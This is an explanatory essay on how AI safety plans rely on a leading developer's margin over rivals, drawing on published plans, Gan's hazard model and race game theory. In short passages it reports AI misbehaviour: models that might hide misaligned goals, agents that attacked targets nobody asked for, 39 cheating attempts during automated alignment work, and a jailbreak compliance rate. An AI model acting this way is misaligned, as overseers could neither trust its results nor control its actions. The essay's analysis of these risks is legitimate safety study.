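# How AI safety safeguards depend on the size of the leader's margin over rivals

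## What an AI lead is and which safety plans rely on one

Companies in the United States build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, known as the frontier, and Chinese companies are some months behind. Several of these companies hope to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person at nearly all intellectual work. Researchers, companies and policy groups have written many plans for making that transition safely. A good number of these plans assume that a careful developer or country will be ahead of its rivals when the most dangerous systems arrive, and that it will use its lead well.

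Such a plan commonly offers four protections: the leader will have time to make its systems safe before anyone overtakes it, will be willing to stop if something looks wrong, will be able to guard its systems against theft, and can bargain with rivals from a position of strength. Each protection works only while rivals are still some months behind, and all four draw on those same months. A developer with a six-month lead that spends four months on safety research has two left when negotiations open.

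### Leads and capability gaps

A lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. A capability gap is the difference in what two developers' systems can do at one moment, and the same gap can take a follower a long or short time to close.

A lead is the gap in capability divided by the follower's speed. Suppose capability could be measured in units, with the leader at 12 and the follower at 6. If the follower gains 1 unit a month, the gap of 6 units is a lead of six months. The same gap would be a lead of three months if the follower gained 2 units a month, and a year if it gained half a unit. The leader's own speed does not affect this calculation, though it helps determine whether the gap will be wider or narrower next month.

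The leader can also use this calculation to work out how long it can pause before the follower catches up. If the leader stops at 12 and the follower keeps gaining 1 unit a month, they are level after six months. If the leader instead slows from 1 unit a month to half a unit, the follower catches up after a year, with both at 18. In both cases, the leader gives up six months' worth of progress at its original speed. People who write about AI strategy call this burning or spending the lead.

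When progress speeds up, the same lead in time means a larger gap in capability. Many researchers expect this acceleration once AI systems do most of the research that improves AI, a period they call an intelligence explosion. If both developers in the example accelerate to 6 units a month, a gap of 6 units is worth one month. A six-month lead, if the leader manages to keep one at that pace, is a gap of 36 units. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of a few months might therefore decide a military contest, because it could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones.

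How to measure a lead depends on the purpose. A general comparing arsenals cares about the size of the gap. A research team needs calendar time to read results, argue about them and repeat a training run, and even a wide gap provides little time if the follower can close it in weeks.

### Whose lead, and when

A company's lead and its country's lead can differ greatly. If an American company is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and eight months ahead of the leading Chinese company, the United States leads China by eight months. But the company, acting alone, can slow down for only two months before its domestic rival overtakes it. To use all eight months, someone has to slow both American companies at once, and in practice that probably means the government.

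A country's total resources are also a poor guide to its lead, because the lead depends on how much goes into a single project. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its detailed scenarios of AI development, argued that China would be only three to six months behind the United States, despite the latter having five times the compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI systems), because both countries split their chips among many companies. Google, probably the American company with the most compute, had about 15% of the world's advanced supply, OpenAI had 5 to 10%, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had barely 1%. China could catch up, or even pull ahead, by concentrating its chips better than the United States does.

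The plans need a lead at some decisive moment in the future, usually the point at which AI systems take over AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave the end of 2028 as his median estimate for that point in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2026. Published estimates of the lead are rough and describe only the present. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, puts American systems "at least several months ahead" of Chinese ones and calls such estimates uncertain. Comparisons of released systems can also miss some of the strongest models, because companies hold some of them back. A lead of several months today may grow to a year by 2028, or disappear if someone steals the leader's best model.

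### Four safeguards that draw on the same months

Alignment is research and testing meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. It takes time partly because some failures may stay hidden. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a capable system with the wrong goals might realise that it has them and hide them, so developers cannot count on finding and fixing each fault as they go. He also expects safety to require extra resources, much as seat belts and airbags add to the price of a car. Researchers call this burden the alignment tax. It can take the form of extra time, extra spending or lower performance, and a developer with a rival close behind can least spare the time.

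Pausing means stopping work on new capabilities. Pacing is a milder form in which a developer deliberately advances more slowly than it could. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. A company that slows down alone can stay ahead only until its lead runs out and a rival, perhaps a less careful one, overtakes it. Executives will have this in mind when they decide whether to stop.

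The third safeguard is security. A trained model consists of weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Guarding them costs money, and strict rules slow down researchers, so a developer in a tight race has reason to skimp on security. Yet security also protects the lead that the other safeguards depend on, because a rival that steals the weights can gain months of work overnight.

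Finally, bargaining power is the leader's ability to get others to accept limits. Rivals may prefer a deal if they expect to lose the race, but they have less reason to sign one if they expect to catch up next month.

A rival catching up could disable all four safeguards at once, which engineers would call a common-mode failure. A single flood can similarly disable both of a hospital's backup generators if they are in the same basement. But the safeguards may be less closely tied together than the generators. A law could require a pause whatever the size of the lead, and a government could pay for security that a company would not buy. A long lead also does not produce any of the four safeguards by itself. Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to have a long lead, complained that no lab had shown much willingness to make major sacrifices for safety.

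### Plans that rely on being ahead

Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, published his book-length essay on 4 June 2024 (Kannegieter, 2024). The leader in his plan is an alliance of democracies headed by the United States, and the rival is China. Aschenbrenner wrote that with a lead of two months, "we have no margin at all for safety", because each side would rush through its own intelligence explosion for fear of the other's. With a lead of about two years, the alliance could use parts of it for safety, for example by delaying six months in the middle of the explosion to get better assurance that its systems were safe, or by devoting a large fraction of its compute to alignment research.

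Aschenbrenner also wanted the lead for diplomacy. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in exchange for nonproliferation and safety norms. He thought a treaty before that point was fanciful, because in a tight race either side could gain too much by breaking it. He also warned that the labs' poor security would lose the lead, since anyone who stole the weights of an automated AI researcher could start their own intelligence explosion. The essay includes all four safeguards, and all of them depend on the same lead. The two-year and two-month figures are illustrations, and he doesn't calculate how long the safety work would take.

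*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives estimates for a wider range of cases. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, orders five situations by the political will each requires and the time for safety work it yields. With strong international cooperation, there are about ten years for safety work. If only the US government is committed, it secures one to three years. If only a leading company is committed, it can use its own lead of two to nine months to reduce the risk of misalignment before handing the work over, quickly and perhaps messily, to AI systems. In the fourth situation, the effort comes from a small team inside a company with little compute and little backing, and in the fifth there is almost no effort.

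Greenblatt's estimates of the risk that AI systems take over run from 7% under international cooperation to 75% where hardly anyone is trying to prevent it. These are one forecaster's judgements, not experimental results, but their order is still informative. The risk is lowest under the plan in which time comes from an agreement between rivals rather than from a lead. Greenblatt nevertheless concluded that most effort should go into the two less ambitious cases, the company with a few months' lead and the small team inside a company.

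In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, Nick Marsh describes a similar government plan. The United States would build a lead of at least a year over China, develop the most capable systems that people can still control, and then use up the lead on automated alignment research, in which those systems do much of the safety work. The government would coordinate with willing AI projects and sabotage uncooperative ones, including Chinese projects. Marsh also sketches a company-led version, in which one or more firms that are somewhat worried about alignment gather as much compute as they can, speed up, and hope to have months of lead to use later. He doesn't say how many months.

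Marsh isn't very enthusiastic about either plan. He thinks an international agreement would be much safer, and his main concern about the government plan is that he cannot see how the race ends well. The United States might use its advantage to impose its will on China and everyone else, or hand control to AI systems before anyone knows whether they are trustworthy. China might see either of these coming and escalate, possibly to war. The two countries might still reach a deal, but by then there would be more chips to track and less trust. Even if the leader uses a year's lead for safety research, it must still decide what to do when the year is over.

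### Anthropic's case for a lead of one to two years

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic argues that democracies have to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party because the political system in which people build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for its use. Authoritarian rule has always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish others, and powerful AI could remove that limit. It would also affect the military balance and speed up research in other technologies. Anthropic describes the competition as a lasting contest on four fronts: model capability, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability through the economic upheaval. It considers model capability the most important.

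In the paper, Anthropic expects that if Chinese labs are level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries will feel more pressure to release products without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to adopt safety rules for fear of falling behind. The paper also cites evidence that Chinese labs take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of the previous year. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models.

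These figures are relevant to whether it matters who leads, but they provide little evidence about whether a longer American lead would make American companies more careful. The safety argument depends on that second claim, which Anthropic supports with reasoning about incentives. Anthropic also competes in the market it describes and stands to gain from some of the policies it proposes.

The paper attributes today's narrow margin to two channels. Chinese labs get American chips by smuggling them or renting data centres abroad, and they practise distillation, training their own models on the outputs of American ones to gain similar abilities. Anthropic thinks that if the United States and its allies close both channels now, while they have a large advantage in compute, they may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In the paper's favourable scenario, American companies release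 a much stronger model in 2028, and China has nothing like it until 2029 or 2030. In the unfavourable scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind, which is close to the gap Anthropic describes today, and China puts them to use faster.

The months of lead are meant to give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules and norms for AI, and to give Washington leverage over Beijing. They also help defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own, and the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had reached that level first, the Chinese government could have used the model to break into American infrastructure.

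Aschenbrenner and Marsh want a lead so that the leader can use it to slow down. Anthropic's paper, by contrast, describes no point at which the leader slows down, and in its favourable scenario the lead is still growing in 2028.

### Burning a lead of a few months

The AI Futures Project returned to the subject with *AI 2040*, a scenario released on 9 July 2026, the date on Axios' *First look* (2026). Greenblatt and Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, are among its six authors. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast, in which the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* also describes what a US president might choose instead in 2028 or 2029, including burning the lead. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* compares this option to the course of the group's earlier scenario, AI 2027, with a bit more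 awareness of the danger.

Under this option, the government regulates American AI companies lightly enough that they still beat China. The size of the lead therefore determines how extensive the safety measures can be. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that such measures cannot slow AI development by more than a few months, and so can address only a small part of the problem. He expects alignment to take more than a year, because developers may have to stop and restart several times on the way to superintelligence. A harsher option in the same scenario adds sabotage of Chinese AI, to keep China from overtaking the United States while it slows down.

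Several of these authors label their plans with the letters A to D, but readers who go to the originals should ignore the letters, because the same label can refer to different things. Marsh uses "burn the lead" for a government plan that involves a lead of at least a year and sabotage of uncooperative projects. *AI 2040* uses the phrase for the milder course, which involves a lead of a few months and no sabotage.

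| Plan | Who is ahead | Lead it relies on | What the months are for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Alliance of democracies led by the US | About 2 years | Delays at critical moments, alignment work, then a deal with China |
| Greenblatt, 2025: government plan | United States | 1 to 3 years | Focused safety work |
| Greenblatt, 2025: company plan | One AI company | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment before a handover to AI systems |
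| Marsh: government plan | United States | At least 1 year | Automated alignment research |
| Anthropic, 2026 | United States and its allies | 12 to 24 months by 2028 | Setting rules and norms, leverage over Beijing |
| AI Futures Project, 2026: "burn the lead" | United States | A few months | Light regulation and guardrails |

Four of the six plans need a lead of a year or more. The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at three to six months, and Anthropic says it is "at least several months", so the United States would still have to build the lead those four plans need. The other two could work with roughly the present lead, but Kokotajlo considers a few months far too short, and the company in Greenblatt's plan would be handing over to AI systems in a hurry.

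The plans also differ in whether they use the same lead for more than one purpose. With a two-year lead, Aschenbrenner's alliance could delay for six months and still be a year and a half ahead when it made China an offer. With a six-month lead, the same delay would leave the alliance no longer ahead when it made the offer. Anthropic's plan avoids this conflict by never using up the lead, but it leaves out the slowdown that the other plans use the lead for.

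A longer lead may not always help. Marsh grants that it could let the United States put a larger share of its resources into safety without falling behind, and might push China towards an agreement. But a country that feels sure of winning has less need for one, and Marsh could not decide whether measures to widen the lead, such as export controls on chips, would do more good than harm.

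## Turning months of lead into alignment work

A lead helps alignment only if the developer uses the time for safety research. The leader stops or slows its capability work, keeps its most capable system for study, moves staff and compute to safety research, and resumes capability work before a rival catches up. How much safer the next system will be depends on what the researchers learn in the meantime.

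### What the leader does with the time

According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the simplest way to stop companies from training stronger models is to require them to spend all their compute on serving customers. They would keep their revenue but have no compute left for safety research. Under a second proposal, companies would give at least 70% of their compute to customers and at least 25% to safety, leaving at most 5% for capability research.

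With months of lead, researchers can study a system that isn't about to become obsolete. They can test whether it behaves differently when it seems to be unobserved, look inside it for signs of deception, retrain it and test it again. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) argues that such work would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

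Moving compute to safety is difficult because much research improves both safety and capability. A company required to do safety research will prefer projects that also make its models more capable. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the code and results. A company that used its safety compute for capability research would then supply all the compute but share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of the experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the safety work less relevant to their real systems.

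The time available also depends on how much the follower relies on the leader. The AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead in capability is four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Much Chinese progress comes from American models and algorithms, so a halt would slow China too.

### What a month buys in Gan's model

The economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives a formula for converting months into safety. The model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The hazard is the monthly rate at which people irreversibly lose control of AI, given that they haven't lost it yet.

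Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies the hazard by e^−S, so each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard. With safety research at its usual level, S grows by about 0.086 a month, and each month of research cuts all later hazard by about 8%. After three months, 77% of the hazard remains, after twelve months 36%, and after twenty-four months 13%.

| Length of pause | Safety knowledge gained (S) | Later hazard remaining | Chance of losing control |
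|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 75% |
| 3 months | 0.26 | 77% | 66% |
| 6 months | 0.52 | 60% | 57% |
| 12 months | 1.03 | 36% | 40% |
| 24 months | 2.07 | 13% | 18% |

The last column gives the total hazard over the whole period. A total hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − e^−H, so the 75% chance at full speed corresponds to a total of 1.386. A twelve-month pause at the start cuts that to 0.493, and the hazard during the pause adds 0.018, which brings the total to 0.511 and the probability to 40%. The other rows repeat this calculation for other lengths of pause.

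These numbers are scenario inputs, not estimates. Gan took the 75% and the 40% from the AI Futures Project, which offered them as an example and stressed its uncertainty. Gan then chose 0.086 so that a one-year pause would turn 75% into 40%, so the twelve-month row only restates a judgement. The AI Futures Project gave the 40% for a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, not for a pause. The 75% is also high compared with surveys of AI researchers, which Gan notes report medians of 5 to 10%.

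How a company uses the pause matters as much as how long it lasts. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan assumes that a company normally spends 50% of its compute on capability research and 5% on safety. If it moves all the capability compute to safety, safety learning goes a little more than twice as fast, and a six-month pause leaves 33% of the later hazard, slightly less than a one-year pause at the usual effort would leave. If it instead uses all its compute to serve customers, learning continues at half speed and six months leave 77%. Returns diminish quickly, since using all compute for safety research provides twenty times the usual safety compute but makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

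Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. Gan shows why this matters for a government that wants to cap the hazard at about 5% a month without delaying any stage of development by more than a year. Before any safety work, the final system's hazard is 57 times the cap. Even with all compute on safety, reducing it to the cap takes at least 17 months at the assumed rate of learning. The government has 30 months, made up of 18 months of full-speed development and the year of delay. If research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both limits.

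Gan also describes a policy that can keep them if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The company spends a year on safety alone, then follows its original development path a year late. Because its compute has quadrupled, it needs only an eighth of its chips for capability research instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. At that level of productivity, the chance of losing control falls to 8%. Customers get no service until development ends, so few companies would choose this policy voluntarily.

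### When waiting adds to the danger

Gan divides the hazard into two parts. State hazard is the danger from merely having a system of a given capability, and it builds up with every month the system is in use. Step hazard is the danger from each advance, when a developer trains a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. Gan compares them to the risks a mountaineer takes with each day spent high up and each stretch climbed.

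AI systems can be dangerous without any further advance. In one incident that worried Amodei, a swarm of OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Stopping the next training run would not have prevented the attacks.

Developing more slowly leaves the step hazard unchanged, since the developer still makes the same advances, but adds months of state hazard. During a pause, the step hazard stops but the state hazard continues. Waiting makes people safer only if the knowledge they gain removes more future hazard than the extra time adds.

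At the start of Gan's scenario, this test is easy to pass. A month of waiting adds about 0.002 to the total hazard, while the usual safety research removes about 0.11. The company reaches the midpoint of the capability scale after 15 of the 18 months, and a month of waiting there adds about 0.05. Researchers would then have to remove at least 5% of the remaining hazard each month to offset that. If the company paused for six months at that point and its researchers learned nothing, the chance of losing control would rise from 75% to about 82%.

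The leader may be able to reduce the state hazard by limiting who can use its system and what the system can reach. This counts against the simplest kind of pause, in which the company devotes all its compute to customers, because that keeps its most capable system in wide use and gives safety research the least support.

### Whether to save the lead for later

If a leader has only a few months to spare, it has to decide when to use them. The AI Futures Project would save them for late in the intelligence explosion, when mistakes are more dangerous and stronger AI systems can help with alignment research. It criticises fixed limits on research compute because they add most of their extra time at lower capability levels, where that time is less useful. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of full-speed development.

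Knowledge gained early also protects against later dangers, so this concentration of danger does not by itself favour a late pause. With Gan's inputs and equally productive research throughout, a one-month pause at the start reduces the total hazard by about 0.11. The same pause halfway up the capability scale reduces it by about 0.035, because the company has a much more dangerous system while it waits. Research would have to be roughly twice as productive at the later point for the two pauses to reduce the hazard equally.

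A leader may well do better to save its lead until its models are stronger, provided it can tell when to use it. Amodei's comparison with bacteria implies that what researchers learn from weak models may not apply to strong ones, and a stronger system can do more of the research itself. But progress is so fast by then that a short delay matters. In Gan's scenario, a company that meant to pause at the halfway point but acted two months late would already have gone through half of the total danger instead of a quarter.

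### What safety measures cost in lead

Most safety measures don't require a pause, and some take very little time. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025), Scott Alexander estimated the cost of current safety demands. The main American bills would require companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help with attacks on infrastructure or with biological weapons. Alexander put the cost of the testing at about $25 million, roughly a thousandth of the cost of training a model such as GPT-6 ($25 billion or more). People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the total to about 1% of the training cost. He allowed another 1% for likely future demands, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips.

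Alexander estimated that the United States had ten times as much compute as China, which he considered worth one to two years of lead. An extra cost of 2% would reduce that advantage to about 9.8 times. If each doubling of compute adds the same amount of lead time, the United States would lose less than a week of its lead.

Alexander's estimate excludes pauses, which he treated separately because most people who call for a pause want China to stop too. A company can easily absorb a 2% surcharge on every training run, but a six-month pause could use up its whole lead.

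Other measures fall between these extremes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much delay the waiting period and two milder measures would cause.

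| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The third measure, postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thought the forecasting model understated the delay a little. A developer that announces a six-week postponement may therefore give up almost none of its lead and gain almost no time for safety. The estimates for the waiting periods are medians of wide distributions, and they assume that companies apply the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland also assumed that the longer waiting period began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a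 model.

### How much of the work AI systems could do

A few months might be enough if AI systems could do years' worth of alignment research in that time. In an April 2026 experiment, Anthropic had its researchers and its AI agents try to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision without losing the strong model's abilities. Two researchers spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23% of the performance that weak supervision loses. The agents then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97% at a cost of about $18,000.

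At that rate, the same agents would work about 4,800 hours in a month, more than two people together work in a year, for around $106,000. The leader could also run many more of them. But hours are a poor measure of progress in alignment. Anthropic's full report notes that a computer could score this task automatically, which isn't true of most alignment research. The Decoder reports that the improvement did not carry over to a production model. Gan's model depends on such transfer, because it assumes that knowledge gained from one system protects people from all the stronger ones that follow.

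A later experiment gave better results. Anthropic had Claude look for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. Claude's fixes closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between a model's original safety score and a perfect one, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic also asked a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its normal training.

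This is the best evidence so far that AI systems can compress weeks of routine alignment work into days. It is weaker evidence about the failures that would justify using up a lead, because Claude was improving scores on known problems, and a system that hides its goals might score well on the same tests. Anthropic also did not check whether the improvements survived further extensive training. In about 1,600 records of the agents' work, a monitor found 39 attempts to cheat. People would have to check the agents' results before relying on them, which could take up much of a short lead.

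### Whether months are enough

Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough, even with AI systems helping. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. The ten-year delay in *AI 2040*, by his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, reflects a similar view. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo thinks people can probably solve alignment given enough time.

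Some alignment work may be impossible to speed up by adding researchers, human or artificial. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* raises the possibility that alignment needs 10 to 30 years of serial research, in which each step depends on the one before. AI agents can try many fixes at once, but they can't start on a question that nobody will think to ask until an earlier one is answered.

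This possibility also casts doubt on the shape of Gan's curve. In the model, every month removes 8% of the remaining hazard, so even a short lead improves safety somewhat. If alignment instead depends on a few discoveries that take years to make, the first six months might remove almost none of the hazard. A lead of four to eight months would cover at most a fifteenth of a ten-year research programme.

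Lifland would still use the lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. If China refused and kept racing, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

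## How the size of a lead affects caution in race models and experiments

A leader deciding whether to slow down has to guess what its rival will do, while the rival makes a similar guess about the leader. Game theory is the mathematical study of such decisions. Researchers who apply it to technology races look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could gain by changing only its own. They reach different conclusions about whether a longer lead makes a leader more careful, mainly because they make different assumptions about how a rival behaves when it is behind.

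### Margin divided by enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that much of this work builds on. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

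A team values winning safely at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Here e is the team's enmity, or how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the two strongest teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a margin Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower has two options. It can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI works with probability s. Or it can overtake by setting its own safety level just below s − Δ, which is worth almost s − Δ. It accepts defeat as long as

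(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a margin of 0.1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. The follower gets 0.1 whether it accepts defeat or barely overtakes. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower would get 0.25 by accepting defeat and almost 0.4 by overtaking, so it would overtake. With a margin of 0.4, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8 without giving the follower a reason to overtake, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

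The model expresses the leader's margin relative to how far complete safety would set a developer back. If that setback is a year, a margin of 0.1 is a lead of about five weeks and a margin of 0.4 is a lead of about five months. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses complete safety once its lead reaches six months, and at an enmity of 1, once it reaches a full year. A longer lead doesn't increase safety any further.

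Halving the enmity increases safety as much as doubling the margin. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) used this relationship in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* to study a pledge by AI companies to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. If all the competitors pledge half, and each values the causes as highly as its own profits, losing the race is half as bad for a company. Enmity then falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and a margin of 0.1 supports a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2. The gain is smaller if companies care less about the causes.

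The model by Armstrong and colleagues makes several simplifying assumptions that matter to the plans for using a lead. Each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what others do later. The team with the highest score always wins. A given level of precaution always lowers a team's score by the same amount, so a team cannot use its lead to find precautions that lower it less.

### Why knowing a rival's position can add danger

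The formula applies only when teams know where they stand. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when no team knows even that. They draw every team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. At an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

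| Maximum capability (µ) | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

When skill matters a great deal, a team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if it is weak, because a strong team expects to win. But even a strong team takes risks once it learns that a rival is close behind. Knowing rivals' capabilities therefore raises the danger with two teams from 3% to 10% when µ is 5. When µ is 1, the same knowledge lowers the danger from 56% to 42%, because some teams discover that they have a comfortable margin.

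The effect of adding teams also depends on what each team knows. If everyone knows everyone's capability, adding teams always raises the danger, because it shrinks the average margin between the top two, from a third of µ with two teams to a sixth with five. If each team knows only its own capability and µ is 5, going from two teams to five lowers the danger from 3% to 1%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others. This decrease is an exception even within the model. The more usual result comes from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), who show, according to Gan's summary, that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

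### Races that luck can decide

A real leader can lose through bad luck, and a rival can find the crucial idea by chance. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) therefore let a higher score raise a state's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. The size of this effect depends on m, which they call decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65% of the time if m is 6, and more than 99% of the time if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches margin divided by enmity, as in the original model.

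When luck matters a lot, cutting corners hardly improves a state's chances, so even close rivals stay careful. Danger generally rises as luck matters less, so a short lead is most dangerous when both sides know how to build the technology and only have to get there first. Luck also changes the effect of information. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, letting states see each other's capabilities is more dangerous than letting each see only its own when decisiveness (m), which is higher when luck matters less, is above 6, and safer when it is below 6.

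The paper illustrates this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take, and its scientists had begun to conceal their work. This fits the model, but the United States was also at war by then, which would by itself explain much of the secrecy and haste.

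Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser runs dangerous tests too, each state gains less from its own precautions, since even a careful leader is exposed to a disaster caused by a careless follower building a similar system. Each state's safety level can fall by as much as half when neither knows its capability, enmity is 1, and both contribute equally to the risk.

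*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also treats a lead as improving the odds of winning. Its model has a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which can race or observe a moratorium, and it assumes that racing against a paused rival adds 0.15 units of capability. A frontrunner that is 0.15 ahead therefore has even odds if it pauses alone. With a lead of 0.3 it is still the favourite, and its chance of winning is 73% if the model's measure of uncertainty is also 0.15. The frontrunner may accept those odds if it considers a moratorium much safer than racing.

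### A leader that lets its rival catch up

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g, which is below 1. Both firms face a risk of disaster only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and the risk may grow with its distance above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

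Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up. The leader may race a certain distance above the threshold, then pauses until either the threshold or the follower reaches it. If the threshold arrives first, the leader moves along with it while the follower closes the gap. Once the firms are level and on the threshold, both move at its speed. If the threshold is too far behind, they race instead, because they would lose too much by waiting for it.

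Which profile can last depends on the effective hazard, a constant risk per unit of time that would reduce the value of racing from the threshold by as much as the actual risk does. In one of their examples, the threshold rises at half of full speed. Racing instead of pacing adds 1 to the growth rate of a firm's profit if its rival's speed stays the same, but only 0.5 if the rival races too. These two numbers separate three regions:

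- If the effective hazard is below 0.5, the extra profit outweighs the danger even when both firms race. Racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level on the threshold cannot keep up a permanent joint slowdown.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both profiles are equilibria. Both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race forever will race as well.
- Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not. Slowing down for a while pays even against a rival that never does.

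In the middle region, whether the leader slows or races depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader is on the threshold with a lead of 0.1 units of time. If the leader slows to the threshold's speed, the follower draws level after 0.2 units of time. If both firms then pace, slowing is worth 0.370 to the leader for each unit of its present profit, compared with 0.345 for racing. If the follower keeps racing and the leader has to resume racing, slowing is worth only 0.340.

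A longer lead makes this leader less willing to slow down. If the lead is 0.5, the follower needs one unit of time to catch up, and the leader gives up its advantage over a longer period before the firms pace together. Slowing is then worth 0.337, less than racing. In this example, the payoff formulas give a turning point at a lead of about 0.29, and a leader with a larger lead races forever. Armstrong and colleagues get the opposite result because their leader uses its margin for safety and still wins. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the lead is a source of profit that a firm must give up to pace. If the effective hazard is above 1, a leader on the threshold will eventually let its rival catch up, however long the lead.

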